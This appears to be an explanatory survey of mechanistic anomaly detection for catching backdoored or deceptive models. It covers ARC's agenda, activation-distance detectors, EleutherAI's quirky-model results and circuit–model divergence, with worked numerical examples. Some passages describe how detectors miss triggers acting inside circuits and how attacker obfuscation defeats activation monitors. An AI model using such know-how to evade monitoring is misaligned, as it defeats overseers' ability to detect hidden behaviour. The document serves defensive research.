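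This is a form of resample ablation in which the hypothesis determines which inputs can supply the replacement. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head in GPT-2 small carries only the identity of the repeated name. For the sentence about Mary and John, we could then replace the head's activation with its activation on any other sentence that repeats "John", even if everything else differs. If the prediction gets much worse, the head was carrying something else that mattered.

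For the function of *s*, *u* and *v*, a trusted input with *s* = 1, *u* = 0.1 and *v* = −0.1 gives an output of 0.99. To test the hypothesis that only *s* matters, the experimenter can replace *u* and *v* with −0.05 and 0.02 from other trusted inputs. The output becomes 0.97, so the hypothesis passes. To test the opposite hypothesis, that only *u* and *v* matter, the experimenter can replace *s* with 0.2. The output drops to 0.03, so the hypothesis fails. The method can also score a single input. If *s* = 0 and *u* = *v* = 2, replacing *u* and *v* with the same trusted values reduces the output from 4 to almost 0.

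Redwood used causal scrubbing to refine accounts of how a small language model performs induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and how an algorithmic model classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Christiano thought causal scrubbing could serve as the explanation in his plan, and expected it to meet difficulties similar to those facing heuristic arguments.

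Causal scrubbing runs the model on a sample of inputs and assumes that the rest would behave similarly. The Alignment Research Center wants to avoid this assumption. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers an estimator that has no structural information about a function and starts from a default estimate of 0 for its average. The estimator checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1, whereas a purely deductive estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, keeping the default of 0 for the unchecked inputs without a structural reason to think they resemble the checked ones. This seems perverse for most functions, but sampling could mislead if a deceptive model behaved well on every sampled input.

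### The missing general algorithm

Christiano divided the plan into three problems: defining explanations, using them to test new inputs, and finding them for real models. He warned in 2022 that there was a good chance nobody could solve the last one.

David Matolcsi, who worked on the agenda at ARC and later left, has a more basic objection, which is that nobody knows what the general algorithm would look like. This worries him more than any particular theoretical obstacle. He is also pessimistic about a simplified version that ARC calls safe distillation, in which a slow, trusted model gives nearly the same answers on the training data as a fast, untrusted one. The detector has to predict the slow model's answer from the fast model's internals, without running the slow model. This version defines an anomaly exactly, but the detector still needs some correspondence between the two models.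 In Matolcsi's counterexample, the slow model is an exhaustive search of chess positions and the fast one is a strong chess network. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further problem. An explanation of limited size has to leave out things that contribute nothing to the model's performance, but it must include any scheming, which may contribute nothing either. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in a comment that the organisation had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

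*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account from inside ARC, largely agrees with Matolcsi about the general algorithm. It cannot begin to explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone at ARC can, although many researchers there are still optimistic. It lists the method as an optional part of ARC's plan. The main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate.

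### What ARC can explain so far

Since 2025, ARC has worked on a testable conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that a deductive estimator, given a short explanation of a network, can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by comparing the estimator with sampling. If the estimator does worse, either the explanation has left out some structure or the estimator has failed to use it.

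According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC had met this standard for several mathematical problems by 2025, including estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of a set of random planes, and how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They applied cumulant propagation to the weights of networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In networks with 256 units per layer, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower when there were four. With eight hidden layers, sampling had the lower error once the method tracked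 cumulants up to fourth order. In theory, the method would regain its advantage in wider networks.

The nonlinear steps required special care. The networks' activation function sets negative values to zero. If two values have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance *c*, their covariance after this step is

*c*/4 + *c*²/(4π) + …

For two different units with *c* = 0.1, the first term gives 0.0250 and the whole series gives 0.0258, so the first term alone is a good approximation. It is much less accurate for the variance of a single unit, which corresponds to *c* = 1. There the first term gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.34. Covariances between different units shrink as a random network gets wider but variances don't, so Wu and colleagues treated repeated units separately. When they removed this and a related correction, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

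Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last activation function so that the average output became the probability that a value exceeds 3. Estimating this probability from 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. With similar computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000.

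These results show that deduction from the weights can beat sampling, but only for averages over many inputs. The anomaly test needs an estimate for one particular input, using only the reasons that explain the trusted data. Trained networks are also much harder to handle than random ones, because training creates structure that is not captured by the independence assumptions. Wu and colleagues have no good guarantees for trained or partly trained networks. They did use their estimates to successfully train an 8-unit-wide network to imitate a random 16-unit-wide one, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest.

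For trained models, ARC now plans to build the explanation during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to follow the training process and record structure as it forms. The explanation would still be about the finished weights, but ARC expects to need the training history to find it. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training the model, the total would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

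## Measuring distance from normal activations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a kind of explanation that nobody can yet derive from the weights of a large language model. The simplest working detectors instead fit a statistical distribution to the model's activations on the trusted set and treat the region it covers as normal. This method assumes that a different mechanism will move the activations outside that region.

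### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean of the trusted data, scaled by how much that data varies in each direction. If *x* is the new activation, *μ* is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

Suppose an activation in the airplane classifier has only two numbers, one that rises when the left wing is easy to see and one that rises when the right wing is. On the trusted photographs, both numbers have mean 5 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.9, because a photograph that shows one wing clearly usually shows the other clearly too. If *u* and *v* are the deviations from the two means, the formula becomes

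*d*² = (*u*² − 1.8*uv* + *v*²) ÷ 0.19.

| New activation | Deviation from the mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (6, 4) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The photograph at (7, 7) shows both wings unusually well. Its ordinary distance from the mean is greater than that of the photograph at (6, 4), but the trusted photographs vary a lot in that direction. At (6, 4), each number is only one standard deviation from its mean, so neither looks suspicious alone. But the combination is rare, so the Mahalanobis distance is more than twice that at (7, 7).

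Real activations have many more dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers at each token, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted inputs than dimensions, the trusted data does not vary in some directions and Σ has no inverse. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which uses the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline, deals with this by adding a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. Another option is to ignore the covariances and scale each number separately. In the example with the wings, this would give distances of 2.83 and 1.41, and the detector would no longer pick out the odd combination.

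### Local outlier factor and quantum entropy

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted data as a single cloud around its mean, which is a poor description if the data forms separate clusters. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and one number in its activations is close to −3 for every "no" and close to 3 for every "yes". If the two answers are equally common, the mean is 0. A new input with a value of 0 then gets the lowest possible distance, even though no trusted input has a value near 0.

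The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a new point with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. It divides the estimated density of trusted points around those neighbours by the estimated density around the new point. A score near 1 means the two densities are about equal. In the example, the new input at 0 is about 3 from its nearest neighbours, so if trusted points within each cluster are about 0.1 apart, it scores roughly 30.

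Both of these scores work online, whereas the quantum entropy score is an offline method. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, based it on the 2021 backdoor defence by Hayase and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted data has variance 1 in every direction and no covariances.
2. Rescale the test batch in the same way, and find the direction in which the batch varies most. A variance well above 1 shows that the batch contains something the trusted set lacks.
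3. Score each test input by a blend of its Mahalanobis distance and its distance from the trusted mean along that one direction.

To see why this can help, suppose the rescaled activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow a normal distribution. Half of the test inputs are anomalous, and their mechanism shifts the activation by 3 units in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, while the shift adds only 9 on average. The Mahalanobis distance would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.53, close to random guessing, while distance along the shifted direction alone would have an AUROC of about 0.97. The test batch has a variance of 3.25 in that direction, compared with 1 for normal inputs, so a detector with a large enough batch can find the direction.

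This only works if many anomalies share a direction. EleutherAI points out that a batch may not help if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, since every anomaly could then be of a new kind.

### Attribution patching

An activation contains everything the layer represents about an input, including information that the model may not use in its answer. EleutherAI therefore also built detectors from estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer. Measuring this directly requires ablating the heads one at a time, but Mistral 7B, another open language model, has 1,024 heads, and each would need its own run.

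Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one forward run and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. Let *f* be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". If a head's activation is *a* and the ablation would replace it with *a*′, then

estimated change in *f* = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*f*/∂*a*.

The gradient ∂*f*/∂*a* measures how strongly *f* responds to a tiny change in each number of the activation. For example, suppose a head outputs (2, 1), its mean over the trusted inputs is (0.5, 1), and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimated effect of mean ablation is −1.5 × 0.4 + 0 × −0.2 = −0.6, so the ablation would make the model favour "Yes" less. The estimate assumes that *f* changes at a constant rate from *a* to *a*′, so it can be wrong when the network is strongly nonlinear.

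The detector puts the estimates for all the heads in a layer into one vector. It then applies the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to these vectors, as it would to activations.

EleutherAI describes a case in which effects could reveal more than activations do. A model might work out both a normal and an anomalous answer to every question and choose between them at the end. Suppose one head writes the normal answer *A*, another writes the anomalous answer *B*, and a later component outputs

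(1 − *s*)*A* + *sB*,

where *s* is 0 on normal inputs and 1 on anomalous ones. The activations of the two heads look the same in both cases. But ablating the head that writes *B* does nothing when *s* is 0 and removes the whole answer when *s* is 1. A detector based on activations could still succeed by picking up *s* itself, which may be one small signal among thousands of numbers.

### Quirky language models

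Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 quirky models for testing such detectors. They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt names the character Alice and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it names Bob.

Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob says yes if it is east of the Greenwich meridian, so he is wrong about New York and Sydney but right about Tokyo and Buenos Aires. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 34 + 25 = 59. All of Bob's answers count as anomalies, including the correct ones.

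The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. Mallen and colleagues chose this split because in practice people may be able to check a model only on easy questions. The split also makes the test harder, since a detector that flagged every unfamiliar question would flag Alice's answers to the hard questions along with Bob's.

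Their detector used the outputs of linear probes rather than raw activations. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an answer from the activations, on Alice's easy questions. They joined the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer and calculated its Mahalanobis distance. They left out the Population dataset, which asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, because the correct answer to every easy question in it was yes.

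Across the other 11 datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With one of the two best types, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on eight datasets. It was lower on the other three (0.88, 0.83 and 0.79), where the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two characters.

These results probably overstate how well the detector recognises a change of mechanism. Every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contained the name "Alice", and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A detector could therefore get a perfect score just by flagging prompts without "Alice".

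### Varying the names

EleutherAI's 2024 update made this shortcut harder to use. It replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and the models learned to answer correctly for one group and by the faulty rule for the other. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the remaining 12 from each group, so every test name was new to the detector, even on normal prompts.

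On Mistral 7B, the detector based on probe outputs performed significantly worse with the varied names. EleutherAI then compared many other combinations of features and scores. It left out two datasets, on authors and capital cities, because the models began to overfit before they learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

The best online detector was the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, with an average AUROC of 0.871. It worked much better when it combined the scores from all layers. On Population, for instance, a single layer had an average AUROC of 0.635, while the combined score separated the two groups perfectly.

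Quantum entropy on activations did better still, with an average AUROC of 0.936. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the nine datasets where EleutherAI tested it. On Sentiment, where the task is to judge whether a review is positive, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.687 for the Mahalanobis distance. Access to the whole test batch helped here, as expected when all the anomalies come from a single rule.

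Attribution patching was clearly better on only one dataset, natural language inference (NLI). The model has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob decides by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.568 on activations and 0.908 on estimated effects. EleutherAI's short summary of the work, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, reports that no method based on attribution patching consistently beat "non-mechanistic baselines" that use activations alone.

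The attribution detectors may have measured the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took activations from prompts with Bob-like names and inserted them into otherwise identical prompts with Alice-like names. On several datasets, the connection between the MLPs in two of the last layers seemed to be important for switching between the two behaviours. A detector that measures only the effects of attention heads cannot find this connection. The experiment could not be used as a detector because it required known examples of the anomaly.

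### Results on Mistral and Llama

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a workshop paper from the same project, compared Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. EleutherAI had not used Llama while developing the detectors, so the comparison also tested whether the methods worked on a new model. The table gives average AUROCs across datasets.

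| Setting | Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Online | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The 0.850 average for attribution on Mistral includes Squaring, an easy dataset missing from Mistral's activation results. Without Squaring, the average is 0.837, slightly below the 0.846 for activations with the same scoring method. The result for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations also differs between reports, from 0.871 in the 2024 update to 0.816 in the 2025 paper.

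The gap between these detectors and one that used only the model's answers is much larger. Johnston and colleagues asked each question again after suggesting that one answer was "no", and measured how far the model's answer shifted. On Mistral, this detector had an AUROC of 0.506, about the same as guessing.

The internal detectors could also recognise Bob when his answers were right. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.790 where they differed. This is good evidence for the field's central claim, that a model's internals can reveal an unusual process behind an ordinary output.

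Results varied far more between datasets than between detectors. The next table averages over the detectors for each dataset.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
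| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic for both models, but for Llama they were close to chance on everything else. The Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations averaged 0.993 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.489 on the other five. The overall average of 0.741 is therefore a poor guide to how well this detector works on either group.

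Some of these failures happened because there was little to detect. Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on SciQ and Hemisphere, nor did Mistral on modular addition. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their published averages include them. Leaving out SciQ and Hemisphere would raise Llama's average from 0.741 to 0.816. Johnston and colleagues also report that Llama failed to separate the characters on the NLI test questions.

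However, Llama did learn the faulty rules for Population and Sentiment, and the detectors still failed there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect. It calls the results discouraging, and EleutherAI gave the work lower priority afterwards.

### When the usual answer changes

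In two of the datasets, the correct answer was unintentionally correlated with difficulty. Population counts a question as harder if the city is smaller, so all of Alice's easy questions were about cities with more than 30,000 inhabitants, and all her hard ones were about smaller places. As a result, the correct answer was always yes for the easy questions and always no for the hard ones used in the test. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

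This kind of shift can mislead a detector. On SciQ, the trusted activations came almost entirely from questions with the answer "true". In the test, Alice nearly always answered "false", which was rare in the trusted set. When Bob disagreed with her, he usually answered "true". In EleutherAI's 2024 results for Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.520 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed but only 0.296 where they disagreed. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means Bob's answers usually looked more normal than Alice's. The detector was probably responding more to the answer than to the process behind it.

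The shift does not always have this effect. Mistral's detectors did well on Population, where the correct answers changed just as completely. Johnston and colleagues described the shift as extreme, but kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform. A designer could avoid much of the problem by including every common answer in the trusted set.

### Mechanisms or separable inputs

It is not clear that these detectors find mechanisms at all. They may only find inputs whose activations are easy to tell apart. To investigate this, EleutherAI measured how far apart the two groups of prompts were at each layer:

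*S* = |*μ*(Alice) − *μ*(Bob)|² ÷ Tr(Σ).

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activation for Alice-like names and the average for Bob-like names. The denominator is the total variance of all the activations. If *S* is 0.01, the two averages are a tenth as far apart as a typical activation is from the overall mean.

This number predicted the performance of the Mahalanobis distance very well. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception. The groups were less separated in Llama than in Mistral, which fits Llama's worse results.

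An operator cannot calculate *S* in advance, because it requires labelled anomalies. The model's outputs are a poor substitute. The separation between the two groups' output logits explained only about 9% of the variation in *S*, so a model can behave very differently for two characters while its internal activations for them stay close together.

Separation arguably reflects the mechanism. To change rules, the model must somewhere represent which kind of character the prompt names, and the gap between normal and anomalous prompts could result from that switch. The detector could not have relied on particular names, because none of the test names appeared in the trusted set. It was also measuring more than difficulty. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for Population at a middle layer, normal and anomalous prompts differed along one direction, while easy and hard questions differed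 along another.

But on modular addition, the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations told the two groups of names apart with an AUROC of 0.999, even though the model had not properly learned to answer differently for them. Fine-tuning had apparently taught Mistral to distinguish the names but not to use the distinction in its answers. On sentiment, Llama's behaviour did change, but the Mahalanobis distance on its activations had an AUROC of only 0.541.

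Researchers have raised a similar objection to ordinary out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods based on a model's internal features wrongly equate being far away in feature space with being out of distribution, and finds that larger models and more data do not solve the problem. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods easily detect inputs far from the training data but often give normal-looking scores to unfamiliar inputs that lie closer. A detector of mechanistic anomalies has the same weakness if a new mechanism leaves the activations near their usual region. An attacker can arrange this deliberately, and Keenan and colleagues report that such obfuscation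 defeats detectors based on activations.

Using a different score on the same activations does not seem to help much. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so the two scores succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Replacing Llama's activations with the features of a sparse autoencoder also made little difference.

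Attribution patching provided more independent information. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on estimated effects was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues found several combinations of model, dataset and layer where activations were no better than chance but attribution did modestly better, and few where the reverse was true. On Sentiment with Llama, for example, estimating how ablations would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer gave an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.541 for activations. This is some support for the idea that effects can help detect anomalies that activations miss. But joining the two kinds of features, or averaging their scores, did not improve the overall results.

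### Adversarial images and later work

EleutherAI also tested the detectors on adversarial images, an anomaly that nobody had trained into a model. These are ordinary pictures with small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In a standard image classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. In a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and a detector based on attribution patching did marginally better. EleutherAI called the experiment exploratory and did not test whether an attacker could design images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

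More recently, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the changes between layers. The method subtracts the residual stream at each layer from that at the next, which leaves only what the layer in between added. It calculates a distance for each difference, ignoring covariances, then combines the distances from all layers with a second Mahalanobis distance that includes them. The covariance matrix for this second step has only one row per layer, so the detector can be fitted on just 200 clean examples.

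On language models with backdoors, the detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. These averages exclude two fine-tuned models that showed the backdoor behaviour even on clean prompts. The detector flagged 12% to 16% of clean prompts, which is a serious drawback when anomalies are rare.

Min and colleagues also tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process. When they hid malicious code in emails, the detector flagged every case on all four models. When they hid it in programming questions, the detector flagged 43% of cases on Llama-3-8B and between 88% and 100% on the other three models. They note that code is out of place in an email, so the difference on Llama probably comes from how unusual the text was.

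They found something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. As a control, they gave the models harmful requests without that wording. The detector still flagged 27% of these requests on Llama-3-8B and 92% on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Since these requests contained no jailbreak, the detector must have been responding to the subject of the request or to the model's normal way of handling it.

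## Comparing a circuit's output with the full model's output

Circuit–model divergence is the distance between a circuit's output and the full model's output on the same input. The designer finds the circuit that produces the model's output on trusted inputs, then runs that circuit alone on each new input. If the two outputs differ much more than usual, something outside the circuit has probably affected the answer. The divergence depends only on the outputs, whereas a detector based on activations can flag an input because of something in a layer that has no effect on the answer.

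*FACADE* (2023), an early proposal for detecting anomalies with circuits, argued that most circuit research starts from features someone has already chosen to study, but a defender rarely knows which features an attack will use. Comparing a circuit's output with the full model's output avoids this problem because the designer needs a circuit only for the normal behaviour.

### The score and its threshold

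Let *M*(*x*) be the full model's probabilities for the next token on input *x*. To run the circuit alone, the designer replaces the activations outside it, for example with those from another input, *x̃*. Let *C*(*x*, *x̃*) be the resulting probabilities. The usual score is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*D*(*x*) = Σ *M*(*x*) × ln[*M*(*x*) ÷ *C*(*x*, *x̃*)],

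where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, calculated this quantity input by input for three published circuits. They were looking for inputs on which the circuits fail, but a detector can use the same formula.

If only two answers matter, the designer can compare logits instead:

*D*(*x*) = |full model's logit difference − circuit's logit difference|.

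Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.37, and the logit score, which is the gap between the two models' Mary–John logit differences, is 2.2. The logit score depends only on these two words. If a trigger made the full model write "nobody" but its Mary–John logit difference still matched the circuit's, the logit score would be 0, while the KL divergence would be large.

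However, the KL divergence can be large even when the circuit and the full model agree on the most likely answer. In one task that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. On the ten inputs with the highest divergence, all above 5, the circuit and the full model still had the same most likely answer.

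The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Split the trusted inputs into two parts, one for finding the circuit and one for setting the threshold.
2. On the first part, estimate how much each connection in the model affects the output. Keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a chosen faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% or more as the usual target.
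3. Choose the values that will replace the activations outside the circuit.
4. Calculate *D* for every input in the second part, and set the threshold at a high quantile of these scores.
5. For each new input, run the full model and the circuit, calculate *D*, and flag the input if it exceeds the threshold.

The quantile in step 4 is an estimate and may be too low by chance. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a correction that adds a margin ε to *p*. The designer sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*p* + ε) × *n*, rounded up, which is probably at least as high as the true *p*-th quantile. With 59 held-out inputs, *p* = 0.95 and ε = 0.04, this is the largest score. The chance that all 59 scores fall below the true 95% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the designer can be 95% confident that the threshold will flag at most 5% of normal inputs.

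The largest of 59 scores may be much higher than necessary, which would cause the detector to miss more anomalies. With a margin of 0.01, the same confidence requires 1,282 inputs. To be 99.9% confident of flagging at most one normal input in 1,000, with a margin of 0.0005, the designer needs 31,236 inputs. These guarantees hold only if new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones.

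### A trigger outside the circuit and one inside it

Consider a model with three components and the output

*y* = 2*a* + *b* + 10*t*.

On trusted inputs, *a* and *b* vary but *t* is always 0. Ablating *t* therefore changes nothing on these inputs, so the search for a circuit leaves *t* out and returns 2*a* + *b*.

| Input | *a* | *b* | *t* | Full model | Circuit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
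| Trusted input | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Trigger sets *t* to 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Trigger raises *a* by 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Both triggers raise the output from 5 to 15, but the detector flags only the first. The second acts through a component that the circuit already includes, so the circuit reproduces its effect exactly. If a trigger raised *a* by 2.5 and set *t* to 0.5, the output would again be 15 and the divergence would be 5. The score therefore measures only the part of a trigger's effect that comes from outside the circuit. Some real triggers may act mostly inside it, since *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors planted during pre-training can work through a model's normal mechanisms.

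A detector based on activations could still catch the second trigger if 6 were an unusual value for *a*. But if *a* often reached 6 on trusted inputs, each detector would treat the input as normal.

The result also depends on which circuit the designer picks. A circuit that included *t* would fit the trusted data just as well, but its divergence would be 0 for both triggers. This is a reason to prefer small circuits. Jenner and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach, in which the detector searches for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flags the input if it finds one. Here the search would find the circuit without *t*. As with Christiano's rule, the designer has to limit which explanations the search can use.

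### How the choice of ablation changes the score

In the toy model, zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation all replace *t* with 0. The three methods give different results if something outside the circuit varies on trusted inputs. Suppose the model has another component outside the circuit, *d*, which adds either 2 or 4 to the output with equal probability. Suppose also that the trigger now raises or lowers the output by only 2.

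| Replacement for *d* | Scores on trusted inputs | Scores if the trigger adds 2 | AUROC | Scores if the trigger subtracts 2 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 0.875 | 0 or 2 | 0.125 |
| Mean, which is 3 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 0.75 | 1 or 3 | 0.75 |
| Value from a random trusted input | 0 or 2 | 0, 2 or 4 | 0.69 | 0, 2 or 4 | 0.69 |

Zero ablation removes the normal contribution of *d* along with its variation, so even trusted inputs have a positive score. A trigger that adds to the output increases this score and is easy to detect. A trigger that subtracts from the output brings the full model's output closer to the circuit's, so the input looks more normal than trusted inputs do. Mean ablation detects both kinds of trigger equally well. Resampling does slightly worse because the random replacement adds noise, but averaging the score over many replacements would raise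 its AUROC to 0.75.

Mean ablation has a different weakness in a real network. If a component's output is always close to −3 or 3 and averages 0, mean ablation gives later layers a value they normally never receive, and they may respond to it unpredictably. Resampling always inserts a value that the model has produced.

The choice of replacement inputs strongly affects the results. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso resampled activations in two ways. The first used a replacement input that closely matched the original, such as a sentence with the same place and object but different names in the name task. The second used any sentence with the same template. A third task, in a small attention-only model, was to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. The table gives the KL divergence over a million pairs of inputs for each task and method.

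| Task | Mean, matched | Mean, any replacement | 99% quantile, matched | 99% quantile, any replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 5.15 | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 2.09 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| Python parameter | 1.38 | 3.91 | 4.57 | 8.03 |

None of these inputs contained a backdoor. On the name task, a detector that allows 1% false alarms would need a threshold of 2.49 with matched replacements and 9.25 without them. A high score can also reflect the replacement more than the input. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the Python task used the same replacement function. It had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even when the original function had no such parameter.

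Matched replacements look better on this evidence, but they may not suit a detector. *Same Task, Different Circuits* describes a standard procedure from 2025 that takes the replacement activations from a counterfactual prompt, meaning one with a different answer. This works well when researchers have written both prompts. But a detector receives arbitrary inputs, and changing a few words to make a replacement could leave the trigger in place. In the toy model, *t* would then be 1 in the replacement too, and the divergence would be 0. The replacements should therefore come from trusted inputs, even though the match will often be worse and the threshold higher.

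### Scrubbed loss

Jenner's 2024 introduction to the field describes a version of the score based on causal scrubbing, in which a hypothesis determines which activations an experimenter can swap. The designer searches for a circuit that keeps the model's loss low on trusted inputs after the swaps. The detector flags a new input if the model's loss on it after the swaps is much higher than on the trusted inputs. Jenner acknowledges that this is hard to do, because it is unclear which circuits to search and how to search them efficiently.

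Scrubbed loss and circuit–model divergence can disagree because loss usually measures the distance from the correct answer and divergence measures the distance from the full model's answer. The table shows how this could happen with the airplane classifier.

| Photograph | Full model | Circuit alone | Scrubbed loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane with hidden wings and a checkerboard | "Airplane" | "Truck" | High | High |
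| Truck with a checkerboard | "Airplane" | "Truck" | Low | High |
| Truck whose load looks like wings | "Airplane" | "Airplane" | High | Low |

Scrubbed loss misses the second photograph because the circuit gives the correct answer without the backdoor. It raises a false alarm on the third, where the normal mechanism has made a mistake. The designer can avoid both errors by measuring the loss against the full model's output, which also removes the need for correct labels. If this loss is cross-entropy, it equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the full model's output, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

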